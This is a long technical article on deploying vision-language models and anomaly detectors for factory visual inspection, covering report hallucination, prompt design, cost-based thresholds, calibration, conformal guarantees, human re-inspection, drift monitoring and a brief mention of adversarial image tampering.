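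In this system, a detector finds the defects, ordinary software converts the position of each one into words, and a small language model writes the report. This design brought the hallucination rate down to 18%. When the software also looked up the matching maintenance procedure and added it to the prompt, the rate fell to 4%, and the share of recommendations that an expert could trace to a procedure rose from 41% to 89%.

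The improvement is probably real, but 4% is likely too optimistic. Malikussaid and Gohar used GPT-4o to grade the reports and told it to check each stated defect against the detector's output, not against the blade. About 21% of the detector's findings were false alarms, and a report that faithfully described one could still get full marks for factuality. Another language model wrote all 947 training reports. A consultant checked 95 of them and rejected 17. If the unchecked reports were similar, about 150 faulty ones stayed in the training set.

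11% of the time, the model made recommendations that the expert could not trace, even with the right procedure in its prompt. The system had only 42 procedures for four types of defect, so software could have copied the procedure into the report once the defect was identified. That would remove copying errors, but the report would still be wrong whenever the defect was misidentified.

Misidentified defects caused most of the errors in *Multi-Modal Agents for Power Distribution Defect Detection* (Quan, 2026), which tested models on a private collection of 26,803 inspection images of power-distribution equipment. The models had to identify each defect and then grade its severity using an official standard. Five models graded between 32% and 43% of all cases correctly, but between 90% and 93% of the cases in which they had identified the defect correctly.

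The two sets of figures fit together:

share graded correctly ≈ share of defects identified correctly × share of those graded correctly

Given five examples of each category, the model Step3 identified 40.0% of defects and correctly graded 91.0% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives 36.4%, almost the same as its overall result of 36.3%. For each of the other four models, the same calculation comes within three percentage points of the overall result. A better copy of the standard would therefore do little to improve the overall result, because the model usually looks up the wrong entry. The 91.0% may also overstate how well Step3 grades defects in general, since defects that are easy to identify may be easy to grade.

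Although the prompts listed every permitted defect name, the best model identified only 14.5% of defects without examples, and several models scored zero. Qwen3-VL-30B went from 0% to 40% when given one example per category. Quan counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact label, so some of the zeros may reflect wording more than a failure to recognize defects. Quan also tested only models that could run locally or met the data-security rules, which excludes some of the strongest models.

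Using such a model to handle the paperwork as well adds further errors. In Quan's tests of complete tasks, such as sending an alert or producing an inspection report, the best model completed 43%. Some models invented equipment to inspect or called the same tool repeatedly, and one failed step often made later steps go wrong.

*SemiFA*, the system for analysing chip failures, also proposes changes to the manufacturing process. Its classifier labelled 5 of 131 defective wafer maps as free of defects. The later severity step, which the paper presents as a second check, receives the classifier's label in its prompt, and such text can sway a model. GPT-4o graded the proposed causes in five cases for how specific, practical and consistent with the evidence they were, but these criteria don't establish whether the causes were correct. The paper recommends that qualified staff review severity ratings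 and process changes before anyone acts on them.

### Whether an explanation supports the verdict

A sentence about frayed wires at the centre-right does not prove that the model examined that spot. Qwen3-VL-4B justified its wrong verdict on the cable just as fluently, by describing the insulation as intact when it was not. The same model writes the verdict and the explanation from the same prompt, so whatever biases one can bias the other.

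Some training data encourages explanations of this kind. For *M3-AD* (2026), researchers gave a model each image and the correct verdict, often with a red box around the defect if the part was defective. They told it to write a diagnosis "as if you personally inspected the sample". A model trained on these texts may learn to find defects, because the texts name real ones. It also learns to write convincing diagnoses, so a convincing diagnosis does not show that the model found anything.

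A model can answer without using the image. *InspectVLM* (2025) describes one that answered "yes" every time after training with fixed prompts, few permitted answers, unbalanced classes and repetitive examples. Such a model would look accurate on a test set where most of the correct answers are "yes".

An explanation is useful when someone can check what it claims. A person can look at the position the model gives for a defect, or software can compare that position with the heat map of a conventional anomaly detector. An engineer can also test the model on development images by pasting the matching area from a good part over the defect. If the model still reports a crack there, the crack in the original picture was not the reason for its answer. Claims about severity, cause and repair usually can't be checked against the picture, so they need other evidence, such as a measurement or a maintenance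 record.

### Working rules for prompts and reports

For an inspection station, these results support the following rules:

- Ask a neutral question and have the software send the same one every time. "Does the part in the second image have a defect?" is suitable, and "Confirm that this part is good" is not. If operators can also chat with the model, their conversations should not change the recorded verdict.
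- Give the model a closed list of answers, such as "no defect", "crack", "missing clip", "scratch", "other defect" and "cannot tell". Without "other defect", the model has to force an unfamiliar fault into the wrong category or pass the part. The software should treat any reply outside the list as a flag.
- Accept "cannot tell" when the picture is blurred or part of the product is hidden, and flag those parts for a person to check. They still count in the error rates. If the model gave this answer for 1% of otherwise accepted good parts on the earlier example line, it would flag nearly 100 more parts a day.
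- Let software look up maintenance codes, and severity grades where a standard fixes them, from a table that the factory controls. The language model can write the description.
- Test paraphrases on development parts before fixing the prompt.

With many open models, a closed list also lets the software read the probability of each permitted answer, as the researchers did for the chipped bottle, and the station can compare that probability with a threshold. A closed list is riskier in training. *InspectVLM* recommends that anyone fine-tuning a model vary the prompts and answers and check that the model can point to what it reports.

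The "cannot tell" option needs its own test, because a model might not use it. An engineer can send pictures of an empty belt, the wrong product and a covered lens, and count how often the model passes them.

For the paraphrase test, the engineer should first run the original prompt twice to see how many verdicts change by chance. Suppose 2 of 200 verdicts change between those runs, but a paraphrase changes 14, including 11 from flag to pass. The wording then affects the verdicts, and the 11 parts show which defects the model could miss when the wording changes. Including one deliberately leading question shows how easily such a question changes the model's verdicts.

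Testing with paraphrased prompts is less necessary for contrastive models that average many phrasings, as WinCLIP does, because a single paraphrase hardly changes the average. For these models, the engineer should instead test whether the detector follows instructions, using parts with damage it has been prompted to ignore.

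## Setting the threshold and using human re-inspection

The station turns a score into a verdict by comparing it with a threshold. With the same model, a lower threshold means fewer misses but more false rejects, so the right setting depends on how serious each type of error is.

### The cost rule

Suppose a part has a probability p of being defective. Flagging it wastes a good part with probability 1 − p, at an average cost of (1 − p) × C_reject. Passing it costs p × C_miss on average. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

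p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_reject, or p > C_reject / (C_reject + C_miss)

If a false reject costs €2 and a miss costs €400, the threshold is a defect probability of 2 / 402, or about 0.5%, so the station should reject even a part that is 99% likely to be good. For a scratch that costs €20 to miss, the threshold rises to 2 / 22, or about 9%.

On the earlier example line, 0.5% of parts are defective, so even before the model inspects a part, its probability of being defective is already at the rejection threshold for a €400 miss. Passing every part would cost €20,000 a day, and rejecting every part would cost €19,900. The example system's 2.5 misses and 199 false rejects cost €1,398 a day.

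The probability has to be right for the line, not for the test set. An engineer can convert one to the other with odds, the probability of a defect divided by the probability of no defect:

odds on the line = odds on the test set × (defective-to-good ratio on the line / defective-to-good ratio in the test set)

A part with a 50% probability of being defective on a balanced test set has odds of 1 to 1. The example line has one defective part for every 199 good ones, so the same part has only a 0.5% probability of being defective there.

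If the model gives only a score, the engineer can skip probabilities and calculate the daily cost of each possible threshold from labelled development parts. On the example line,

daily cost = €20,000 × miss rate + €19,900 × false-reject rate

Setting a threshold works with any score that ranks defective parts above good ones. Probabilities are still useful when defect types have different costs or when the factory has to decide which parts a person should examine.

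### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 1 in 200 of the parts it rates at 0.5% turn out to be defective. The usual check is a reliability diagram. *VL-Calibration* (2026) builds one by sorting answers into ten equal bins by confidence and plotting the average confidence in each bin against the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

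ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|

For inspection, the same calculation can compare the predicted probability of a defect with the share of parts that are defective. But a low ECE does not show that the 0.5% threshold is in the right place. If the model gives a large group of parts a 0.1% probability of a defect when 0.6% are defective, the error is only half a percentage point, but the station passes parts it should flag. A model that gives every part on the example line a 0.5% probability has an ECE of zero, yet it cannot distinguish defective parts from good ones.

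Engineers can correct a badly calibrated score without retraining the model. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that maps scores to observed frequencies, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that, on text mathematics questions, isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 examples. Fifty examples are far too few for a threshold of 0.5%, because 50 parts that each have a 0.5% chance of being defective would include a defective one only about a fifth of the time. Checking calibration near the threshold takes thousands of parts.

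### Confidence from multimodal language models

An engineer can ask a multimodal language model to state its confidence in words, or have software read the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. Most published tests of these methods use general questions about pictures, not inspection images.

Stated confidence is often much too high. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on several sets of questions. On a set covering many academic subjects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 39% correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 50 percentage points. GPT-4.1 answered 65% correctly with an ECE of 32 points. OpenAI's o3, which can reason with images, answered 74% correctly with an ECE of 5 points, but its ECE rose to 24 points on a set of visual mathematics problems. Newer models may be better calibrated.

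Even an accurate confidence figure may be too coarse. If a model answers "no defect" with 99% confidence, the implied probability of a defect is 1%, twice the threshold in the example. A model that reports confidence in whole percentages could pass a part only if it reported 100%.

Probabilities read from the answer itself tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, compared both kinds of confidence in seven models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives results for two models on two of the sets. Here AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones:

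| Model and question set | ECE, stated | ECE, answer probability | AUROC, stated | AUROC, answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMBench | 37.6 | 4.4 | 45.9 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4o, MMBench | 6.0 | 7.6 | 69.7 | 91.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMStar | 29.3 | 12.3 | 43.9 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o, MMStar | 21.7 | 28.4 | 59.0 | 74.0 |

On both sets, Qwen tended to state higher confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. But for several open models on MMMU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, stated confidence ranked answers better than answer probabilities did.

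*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a very different result for the same Qwen model. The model's confidence averaged 0.999 over 2,000 short answers, but only 55.6% of them were correct, so no threshold could separate the correct answers from the wrong ones. The paper suggests that this may be partly due to how it combined the probabilities of the words in each answer. Dang and colleagues instead compared the probabilities of fixed option labels, which is closer to the closed list of answers recommended for an inspection station.

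Reasoning before answering can also make the answer's probability useless as a measure of uncertainty. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), three models rated emotions with their "thinking" mode on, and the probability of the selected answer was nearly always close to 1. With little or no thinking, the probabilities were more spread out. The written reasoning has usually determined the answer already, so little uncertainty remains in the final word. Engineers who want usable probabilities should probably switch this mode off, then check the result on labelled parts.

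### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods set a threshold that limits the miss rate without needing calibrated probabilities. In their simplest form, they work as follows:

1. Collect n defective parts that played no role in training or tuning, and record the model's score for each.
2. Choose the allowed miss rate α and calculate k = α × (n + 1), rounded down.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, and flag every new part that scores at least that much.

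With 299 cracked parts and an allowed miss rate of 1%, k is 3, so the threshold is the third-lowest score. If a new cracked part comes from the same source as the other 299, its score is equally likely to have any of the 300 ranks. The station misses the part only if its score is among the lowest three, and the probability of that is 3 / 300, or 1%. With fewer than 99 cracked parts, k would be zero, and the station would have to flag every part to meet the limit.

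This guarantee holds for any model, because a poor one gets a threshold low enough to reject most good parts. It applies to the average miss rate over all the sets of 299 parts the factory might have collected. For any one set, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1% is about 42%. Using the lowest score instead of the third-lowest cuts that chance to 5%, by the same calculation as the 299-part acceptance test, but causes more false rejects. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes an earlier algorithm by Tong and colleagues that chooses which score in the ranking to use to give this stronger guarantee.

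A limit on the overall miss rate can hide frequent misses of a rare defect, just as overall recall can. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) makes this objection and notes that separate limits become uninformative when a defect type has too few examples. If each type has enough examples, the engineer can calculate a threshold for each and use the lowest.

*Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (Shen and Liu, 2025) applies a more general version, conformal risk control, to outlines of defects on steel. This method can limit the average of any error measure that never rises as the detector flags more pixels. The share of defect pixels missed meets this condition, but the paper uses the share of flagged pixels that are not defects, which can rise when the added pixels are mostly background. The missed share is therefore the better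 measure for anyone adopting the method.

All these guarantees depend on the calibration parts and the new parts being exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. A changing production line breaks this assumption. Suppose the lamp fades and every crack scores 0.05 lower. The station now also passes cracks that used to score less than 0.05 above the threshold, and the original calculation does not detect the change. A new mould or supplier can have the same effect. Scratches made with a scribing tool may never have been exchangeable with real ones.

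### Which parts people should re-examine

Factories often have people re-check only the flagged parts, since there are few of them and most are good. On the example line, the system flags 47.5 defective parts and 199 good ones a day. If inspectors wrongly release 10% of those defective parts, the number of defective parts leaving the factory each day rises by 4.75, from 2.5 to 7.25.

Inspectors could save all 199 good parts, worth €398, but the additional misses would cost €1,900. Before wages, re-inspection saves money only if inspectors wrongly release fewer than about 2.1% of the defective parts (398 / 19,000). If a miss costs €20 instead of €400, the same additional misses cost €95, and re-inspection could be worthwhile. A factory can measure its own wrong-release rate by slipping known defective parts in among the flagged ones. According to the earlier table, it would need 149 such parts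 with no wrong releases to show that the rate is below 2%.

Inspectors can reduce misses only if they also see parts that the model would pass. One way is to send them the parts that score just below the threshold. Another is to audit a random sample of everything the model passes. The table compares these arrangements, assuming that people catch 90% of defective parts and never reject a good one. It also assumes that the 200 parts just below the threshold include 1.5 of the 2.5 missed ones:

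| Arrangement | Parts people examine | Daily misses | Good parts rejected | Daily cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No re-inspection | 0 | 2.5 | 199 | €1,398 |
| Flagged parts | 246.5 | 7.25 | 0 | €2,900 |
| 200 parts just below the threshold | 200 | 1.15 | 199 | €858 |
| 200 random passed parts | 200 | 2.45 | 199 | €1,380 |

The result for uncertain parts depends heavily on the last assumption. A part whose defect disappeared when the software shrank the image scores like a good part, so it won't be near the threshold. The random audit is a poor way to catch defects because it finds a missed part only about once every three weeks. But it includes parts the model passed with confidence, so it can reveal misses that the other arrangements never would.

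The order of the steps also matters. In *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026) describe a system they designed to inspect Philips shavers and send uncertain units to people. But a detector first accepts every unit below its threshold. Only flagged units reach the step that estimates uncertainty, so people would never see a unit whose pass was doubtful. The team has not yet tested the full system, and its best three-way defect classifier labeled 20 of 24 test images correctly.

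A multimodal language model can do the second inspection instead of a person. Li, Chen and Yang (2026), in *UACR*, sent alarms and parts that scored just below the threshold to a version of Qwen3.5-9B. They had trained it on half the defective test images from three of their four public datasets. On the remaining images, sending 45% to the language model raised average accuracy from 83.5% with the detector alone to 93.2%.

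Balanced accuracy rose much less, from 83.0% to 86.8%. The two gains differ so much that the combination must have got worse at recognising either good or defective parts on at least one dataset. Good images were probably the majority, so the language model likely cleared many false alarms but also released some defective parts, as people do.

### How AI advice affects inspectors

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues describe an experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Zug. Each worker had up to 35 minutes to judge 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with a picture of a good board for comparison. All the workers saw a quality score from an AI system. A randomly selected group also saw a heat map of suspected defects.

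The false-reject rates in the table follow from the balanced accuracy and detection rates in the paper:

| | Defective boards caught | Good boards rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with score only | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Workers with score and heat map | 93.0% | 0.4% |
| AI system alone | 92.9% | 1.7% |

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the system would have done alone. They overruled 6.5% of its correct predictions, compared with 1.4% in the heat-map group, so part of their problem was that they relied on it too little. The heat maps also helped workers notice the system's mistakes. Workers with heat maps overruled 96.9% of its wrong predictions, against 86.4% for those without, and took no longer, at about five seconds per picture. However, the system's results imply only five wrong predictions among the 200 pictures, so this comparison depends on very few boards. The study had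 no group without AI advice, and 14% of the boards were defective, far more than on most production lines.

The same researchers repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but the radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without them. Those with heat maps overruled fewer of the system's wrong predictions (50.8% against 57.7%), which suggests over-reliance on the system.

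Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) tested the effect of wrong explanations in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*. In their second experiment, 30 volunteers who were not professional inspectors had five seconds to find a fracture in a picture of 81 chocolate bars. They first saw a simulated AI system's verdict on whether the chocolate was faulty, and in half of the experiment a red box also marked the supposed fault.

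When the box was in the right place, errors fell from 32.7% to 1.9%. When it marked an undamaged bar and the fracture was elsewhere, errors rose from 29.3% to 54.1%. Eye tracking showed that errors rose because people searched less. They spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the picture instead of 2.6, and they looked at the fracture in 54% of cases instead of 75%.

By these figures, boxes reduce the total number of missed faults unless more than about 55% of them are in the wrong place, assuming people's trust stays the same. Few useful detectors would misplace that many boxes overall, but one could do so for a particular type of small defect. The Siemens and chocolate results are therefore compatible, because location cues help when they are usually right and do harm on the defects that the model locates badly.

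Uncertain parts are harder to handle because the model's advice is least reliable there. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing them the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy did not improve significantly, and they adopted its wrong answer more than half the time. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also found that people checking facts relied too heavily on the model when they saw its full output. Showing them only search results neither misled nor helped them.

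Neither study involved inspection, but both suggest caution about giving inspectors a fluent written diagnosis of an uncertain part. It is safer to have inspectors record a verdict before they see the heat map, then let them revise that verdict. Keeping both verdicts would also show the factory how often the heat map corrects a mistake and how often it causes one.

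## Keeping the system reliable in operation

The error rates from an acceptance test hold only while the parts, lighting, camera and software stay the same. In a factory, lamps fade, oil mist settles on the lens, the purchasing department switches to a cheaper supplier, and a software provider replaces its model. When the images in use come to differ from the test images, engineers call the difference a domain shift. Some shifts fill the reject bin within an hour, but others only increase the number of missed defects, which nobody at the station can see.

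### What changes and how it shows

| Change | Usual sign | How to confirm the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fading lamp or stray sunlight | Brightness drifts over weeks or follows the time of day | Photograph a grey reference tile |
| Dirt on the lens | Pictures lose sharpness, or every heat map lights up at the same spot | Clean the lens and photograph the same part again |
| New camera or lens | Scores jump on the day of the change | Photograph the same parts with both cameras |
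| New supplier or surface finish | False rejects rise in some batches only | Sort the rejects by batch |
| New product variant | False rejects or "cannot tell" answers rise for one variant | Sort the rejects by variant |
| New type of defect | Often none | Check customer returns, later tests and audits of passed parts |

New defects are the hardest to notice because the station may pass them. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) describes a trained vision model that flags suspicious images of sensors for a particle detector at CERN. On scans from production, it missed a few images with light scratches or dust, and some with types of anomaly absent from its training data. The team judged the model good enough to use and planned to retrain it as production supplied more examples.

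### How much performance falls

Researchers have measured how changes to images affect AUROC, a measure of how well a detector ranks defective images above good ones. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) used software to darken some test images and make others look as if the camera had moved back. They tested CSAD, SALAD and other detectors designed to find missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) added noise, blur, shadows and other distortions to several industrial datasets. It also used AeBAD, whose photographs include real changes of background, lighting and camera angle.

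*Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) tested a detector built on the vision-only foundation model DINOv2, using images from the MVTec AD 2 dataset. For that dataset, Heckler-Kram and colleagues photographed the same objects under several kinds of light.

| Detector | Change | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | Simulated darkness or distance | 97.7% | 68.1% |
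| SALAD | Simulated darkness or distance | 96.4% | 62.3% |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | Simulated darkness or distance | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| PatchCore | Simulated noise, blur, shadows and other distortions | 91.6% | 74.4% |
| PatchCore | Real changes in AeBAD | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| INP-Former | Real underexposure | 68.2% | 64.2% |
| INP-Former | Real overexposure | 68.2% | 69.3% |

The rows differ partly because the researchers calculated AUROC differently. Efe and Temizel pooled normal and altered images, so a dark image of a good part that scored above a bright image of a defective one counted as an error. Liang and Osorio Rivera compared good and defective images only under the same light. If darkness raised every score equally, their AUROC would not change, but a station with a fixed threshold would start rejecting good parts. The pooled figure is therefore closer to what a factory would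 experience, although *Robust AD*, a benchmark built on real changes, warns that simulated changes often fail to capture real variation. The INP-Former figures are also imprecise because they are based on only 4 to 12 good images per product in each kind of light.

In Efe and Temizel's test, many altered images of good products scored higher than the median unaltered image of a defective one. A station with this problem would reject many good parts, and staff would notice quickly. The greater danger is that someone then raises the threshold to stop the rejects. The reject rate returns to normal, but the station may now pass defects it used to catch.

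Efe and Temizel's own classifier lost less than a point. They trained it on pictures of good products and on copies that an image editor had altered to show a fault, such as two pins in one compartment. Both groups had similar lighting, so the classifier could learn the fault instead of measuring distance from stored good images. Efe and Temizel make no claim about real changes in lighting.

Lighting changes can degrade a detector's heat maps more than its verdicts. Under one lighting change, INP-Former lost 1.7 points of AUROC but 9.3 points of AU-PRO, which measures how completely a heat map covers each defect while marking few good pixels. *SuperAD* reports that MSFlow, a conventional detector, lost 51% of its AU-PRO score under mixed lighting. The performance of common detectors also fell by 1.7 to 16 points when *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with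 Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds in MVTec AD. A fixed camera and a tight crop avoid much of the problem with backgrounds.

Software cannot simply subtract the effect of lighting from an image, because lighting and defects have similar effects. *NFAD* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the vectors that represent image patches deviate from those expected of a good part. With the foundation-model encoders tested, between 37% and 48% of the deviation at defects lay along 32 directions that lighting and background also affect. The vectors have 768 dimensions, so 32 random directions would account for about 4%.

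There is less evidence on models that use language. *RobustMAD* tests small multimodal language models on images with motion blur and low light, but notes that comprehensive studies of their robustness are still lacking. Nakata (2026), in *VID-AD*, reports that comparing written descriptions of images is less sensitive to changes in background and image quality than comparing visual features. Comparing descriptions works best when words can express the fault. For example, a description can still record a missing screw when the light is dim, but it may omit a faint scratch.

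Language-guided models may also have an advantage when products change often. *Real-IAD Variety* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the performance of conventional detectors fell by 10% to 20% when they had to cover 160 product categories instead of 30, while zero-shot and few-shot methods held up well. However, building a detector on a foundation model does not guarantee that it will work on new products. Liang and Osorio Rivera took a version of INP-Former trained on other products and tested it on VisA, where it scored 51.5%, about the same as guessing. It scored 94.4% after they retrained about 5% of its parameters on defect-free VisA images.

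When conditions change but the product does not, a few new images may be enough to correct a detector. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses up to eight images of good parts taken under the new conditions. At each position in the image, it finds the directions in which the feature vectors of these images differ, then removes those directions from the feature vectors of later images. On MVTec AD 2, this raised WinCLIP's AUROC from 62.9% to 79.3% and PatchCore's from 68.7% to 83.6%. On AeBAD, the gains were 0.6 and 2.2 points, respectively.

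The larger gains would probably be smaller on a new batch, because MVTec AD 2 shows the same objects repeatedly. When the researchers removed all pictures of the objects used for the correction, the gains shrank. The method also needs every part in the same position. An engineer with a fading lamp should replace it before trying the correction.

### The Silverline inspection cell

Engineers at the Silverline kitchen-appliance factory in Turkey met several of these problems while installing an inspection cell for cooker hoods. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that works beside an operator and moves a camera over each hood's glass and metal surfaces. A second arm tests the hood's functions. To detect defects, the team trained YOLOv8 on pictures of hoods. The cell contains no vision-language model, but one would face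 the same reflections and software faults.

| Indicator | Before | With the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Quality check per hood | 82 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Operators at final control | 3 | 1 |
| Resource efficiency | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Operators' confidence in their own ability | 5.13 | 4.95 |
| Operators' readiness for new technology | 3.18 | 2.88 |

The detector's accuracy was about 85%, and the paper gives no miss rate. Most of the errors were false alarms on white hoods, where the detector mistook lit button icons for defects. Ünal and colleagues considered this acceptable because an operator checks every flagged spot and can dismiss false alarms, but that check does not catch defects the detector fails to flag. Eye tracking showed that operators looked at the hood 82% less often (elsewhere the paper gives the same figure for viewing time), so they are probably less likely to find those defects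 themselves.

Overhead lights caused reflections and shadows on the metal and glass. The team added and repositioned lamps, fitted a polarising filter to the camera, and added pictures taken under the new lighting to the training set. The robot could not reach some surfaces until the engineers moved the camera platform and planned a new path.

Other faults had nothing to do with image recognition. The two robots used the same names for their software messages, and neither worked reliably until each had its own names. Operators also had to start a series of programs by hand in the right order, until the engineers added a single start and stop button.

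Operators reported significantly lower mental demand and welcomed the reduced noise and physical effort. Several also felt less engaged in the work and were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI.

Ünal and colleagues do not report whether the detector stayed accurate in later months. They suggest letting it learn continuously from new variants and finishes. That could help it keep up with production, but every update would create an untested model.

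### Monitoring when true labels are rare

A factory rarely learns the true condition of a part that the station passes, so it must monitor indirect signs of problems. The easiest to monitor are image statistics such as average brightness, sharpness, the share of overexposed pixels and the position of a fixed mark. A grey tile in the camera's view helps distinguish a change in lighting from a change in the parts.

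Embedding distance reveals changes that such simple measures miss. The software converts each new picture into a vector and measures its distance from the nearest vector of an approved picture. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes an alarm based on this distance for a motor-production cell, where the anomalies included changed lighting. The cell's separate check for soldering failures caught only 78% of them, and periodic human inspection remains necessary, according to the paper.

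An embedding alarm cannot show whether the light or the parts have changed, for the reason Cao and colleagues found, so a person has to look at the pictures. The alarm can also fail to go off when a change matters. For example, a film of dirt that hides a scratch two pixels wide may hardly affect the embedding of the whole picture.

A chart of the reject rate is useful for detecting a rise in false rejects but poor for detecting misses. Suppose dirt on the lens raises the miss rate on the earlier example line from 5% to 20%. The station now misses 10 defective parts a day instead of 2.5, which costs an extra €3,000 a day at €400 per miss. The number of flagged parts falls from about 247 to 239, but chance alone makes that number vary by about 16 from day to day.

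The table compares this chart with two checks that use known answers. It assumes that auditors find every defect and that the known defective parts are as hard to detect as ordinary ones:

| Check | Average time to an alarm | Additional misses by then | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily count of flagged parts, with an alarm beyond three standard deviations | More than 200 days | More than 1,500 | One in about 400 days |
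| Audit of 200 passed parts a day, with an alarm at 4 missed parts in 20 days | 34 days | About 260 | One in about 970 days |
| 20 known defective parts a day, with an alarm at 5 misses | 2.7 days | About 20 | One in about 390 days |

With the reject chart alone, the additional misses would cost more than €600,000 on average before an alarm. Regularly sending known defective parts through the station would reduce that to about €8,000. Audits are slower, but they can reveal new types of defect that the known parts don't contain.

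If the factory uses the same 20 test parts every day, the engineer should compare each part's scores over time as well as count misses. A crack that scored 0.71 in January and scores 0.62 now is still above a threshold of 0.60, but another small drop could cause the system to miss it. Staff have to count the test parts when they remove them from the line, so that none reaches a customer, and replace any that handling has marked.

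Reject counts are slow to show that an inspection system is missing more defects, even on a line that produces many. *DVQI* (2023) reports on a system at an electronics manufacturer that checked 9,218 circuit boards in one month and caught 473 defective ones. If it had caught a tenth fewer, the monthly count would have fallen by 47, about twice the usual variation from chance, but a month with fewer defective boards could have produced the same fall.

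### Hosted models and models run on site

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can change it without anyone at the factory touching the station. Requesting an exact version, as in the acceptance test, reduces this risk. The factory can also check for changes by sending the model the same 200 stored pictures every night and comparing its answers with earlier ones, allowing for the usual variation between runs.

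Testing the system on both stored pictures and known defective parts helps locate a fault. If its answers on the stored pictures stay the same but it does worse on the known parts, the cause is probably the camera, the lighting or the parts themselves. If both results change, the engineer should look first at the model and the software.

Providers also retire old models, and the factory needs an accepted replacement before the shutdown date. On the example line, collecting 299 cracked parts takes 60 working days, or about three months. A factory that collects and labels defects all year can start testing at once. It can reuse its sealed pictures to test the new model as long as nobody has used them to adjust the prompt or threshold.

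The plant needs to decide in advance how the station will handle outages and delays. If the service is unavailable for 0.1% of production time, about 2,400 of the line's 2.4 million parts a year get no verdict. About 12 of these are defective, and the station would miss them all if it let the parts through. It can instead hold the parts or inspect them with a conventional detector. If the station treats late answers as flags and 1% of answers arrive too late for the reject gate, about 100 extra parts a day go into the reject bin.

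Pictures sent to a provider can reveal an unreleased product or how often a process fails. The contract should state how long the provider keeps them, who can see them and whether the provider may use them for training. Cropping each picture to the inspected area limits what leaves the plant.

A model run on site avoids most of these risks, but the factory has to buy and maintain the computers. Silverline's detector runs on a workstation with a consumer graphics card and takes about 0.25 seconds per picture, or about 0.5 seconds including network transfer inside the cell. INP-Former takes 40 milliseconds on an NVIDIA L4, a data-centre processor, or 14 milliseconds with a smaller encoder that lowers its AUROC on MVTec AD by about half a point. Large multimodal language models need far more computing power, so an on-site model will often be smaller than the hosted alternative.

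A factory can also use models that are trained in the cloud but run at the line, such as Cognex's. Cognex says that production images stay local during inspection. But engineers also use its cloud platform to collect and label production images for training, so a customer should ask where those are stored.

### When to repeat the acceptance test

A change that can affect the verdict on any part calls for a full retest. If the change concerns only one product or defect, a partial test is usually enough:

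| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| New model version or retrained model | Full |
| New prompt, reference image or method of reading the answer | Full |
| Different type of camera, lens or lamp, or different image size | Full |
| New product variant, supplier or finish | Partial, with good and defective parts of that kind |
| New type of defect | Partial, with its own allowed miss rate and set of parts |
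| New threshold | Recalculation from recorded scores that nobody used to choose it |
| Identical lamp or camera, or a cleaned lens | Reference tile and known defective parts, then a full retest if the scores differ |

A partial test needs as many defective parts of the relevant kind as the original acceptance test would have needed to establish the same limit.

Recalibrating with eight new pictures can change every score, but a full test after each batch would cancel the method's advantage. The factory could instead test the recalibration procedure on several past batches, including some runs with poorly chosen calibration pictures, and then check each new batch with parts known to be defective.

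Every recorded verdict should include the model version, prompt, threshold, camera and time. If a fault is discovered later, the factory can find the affected parts instead of recalling everything. Engineers should also keep the previous version ready to run and, where possible, change one thing at a time.

### Tampering

An attacker could alter the model's score by changing a picture in ways people can't see. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) tested whether CLIP could identify everyday photographs from outside a given set. CLIP's AUROC fell from 94.7% to below 10% when the researchers changed each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range. An AUROC that low means CLIP ranked most pairs of images the wrong way round.

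*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) ran similar tests on detectors, attacking them on three industrial datasets, MVTec AD, VisA and BTAD. It also proposes a detector, AdvRAD, which withstood the attacks better than the others, even those with additional defences.

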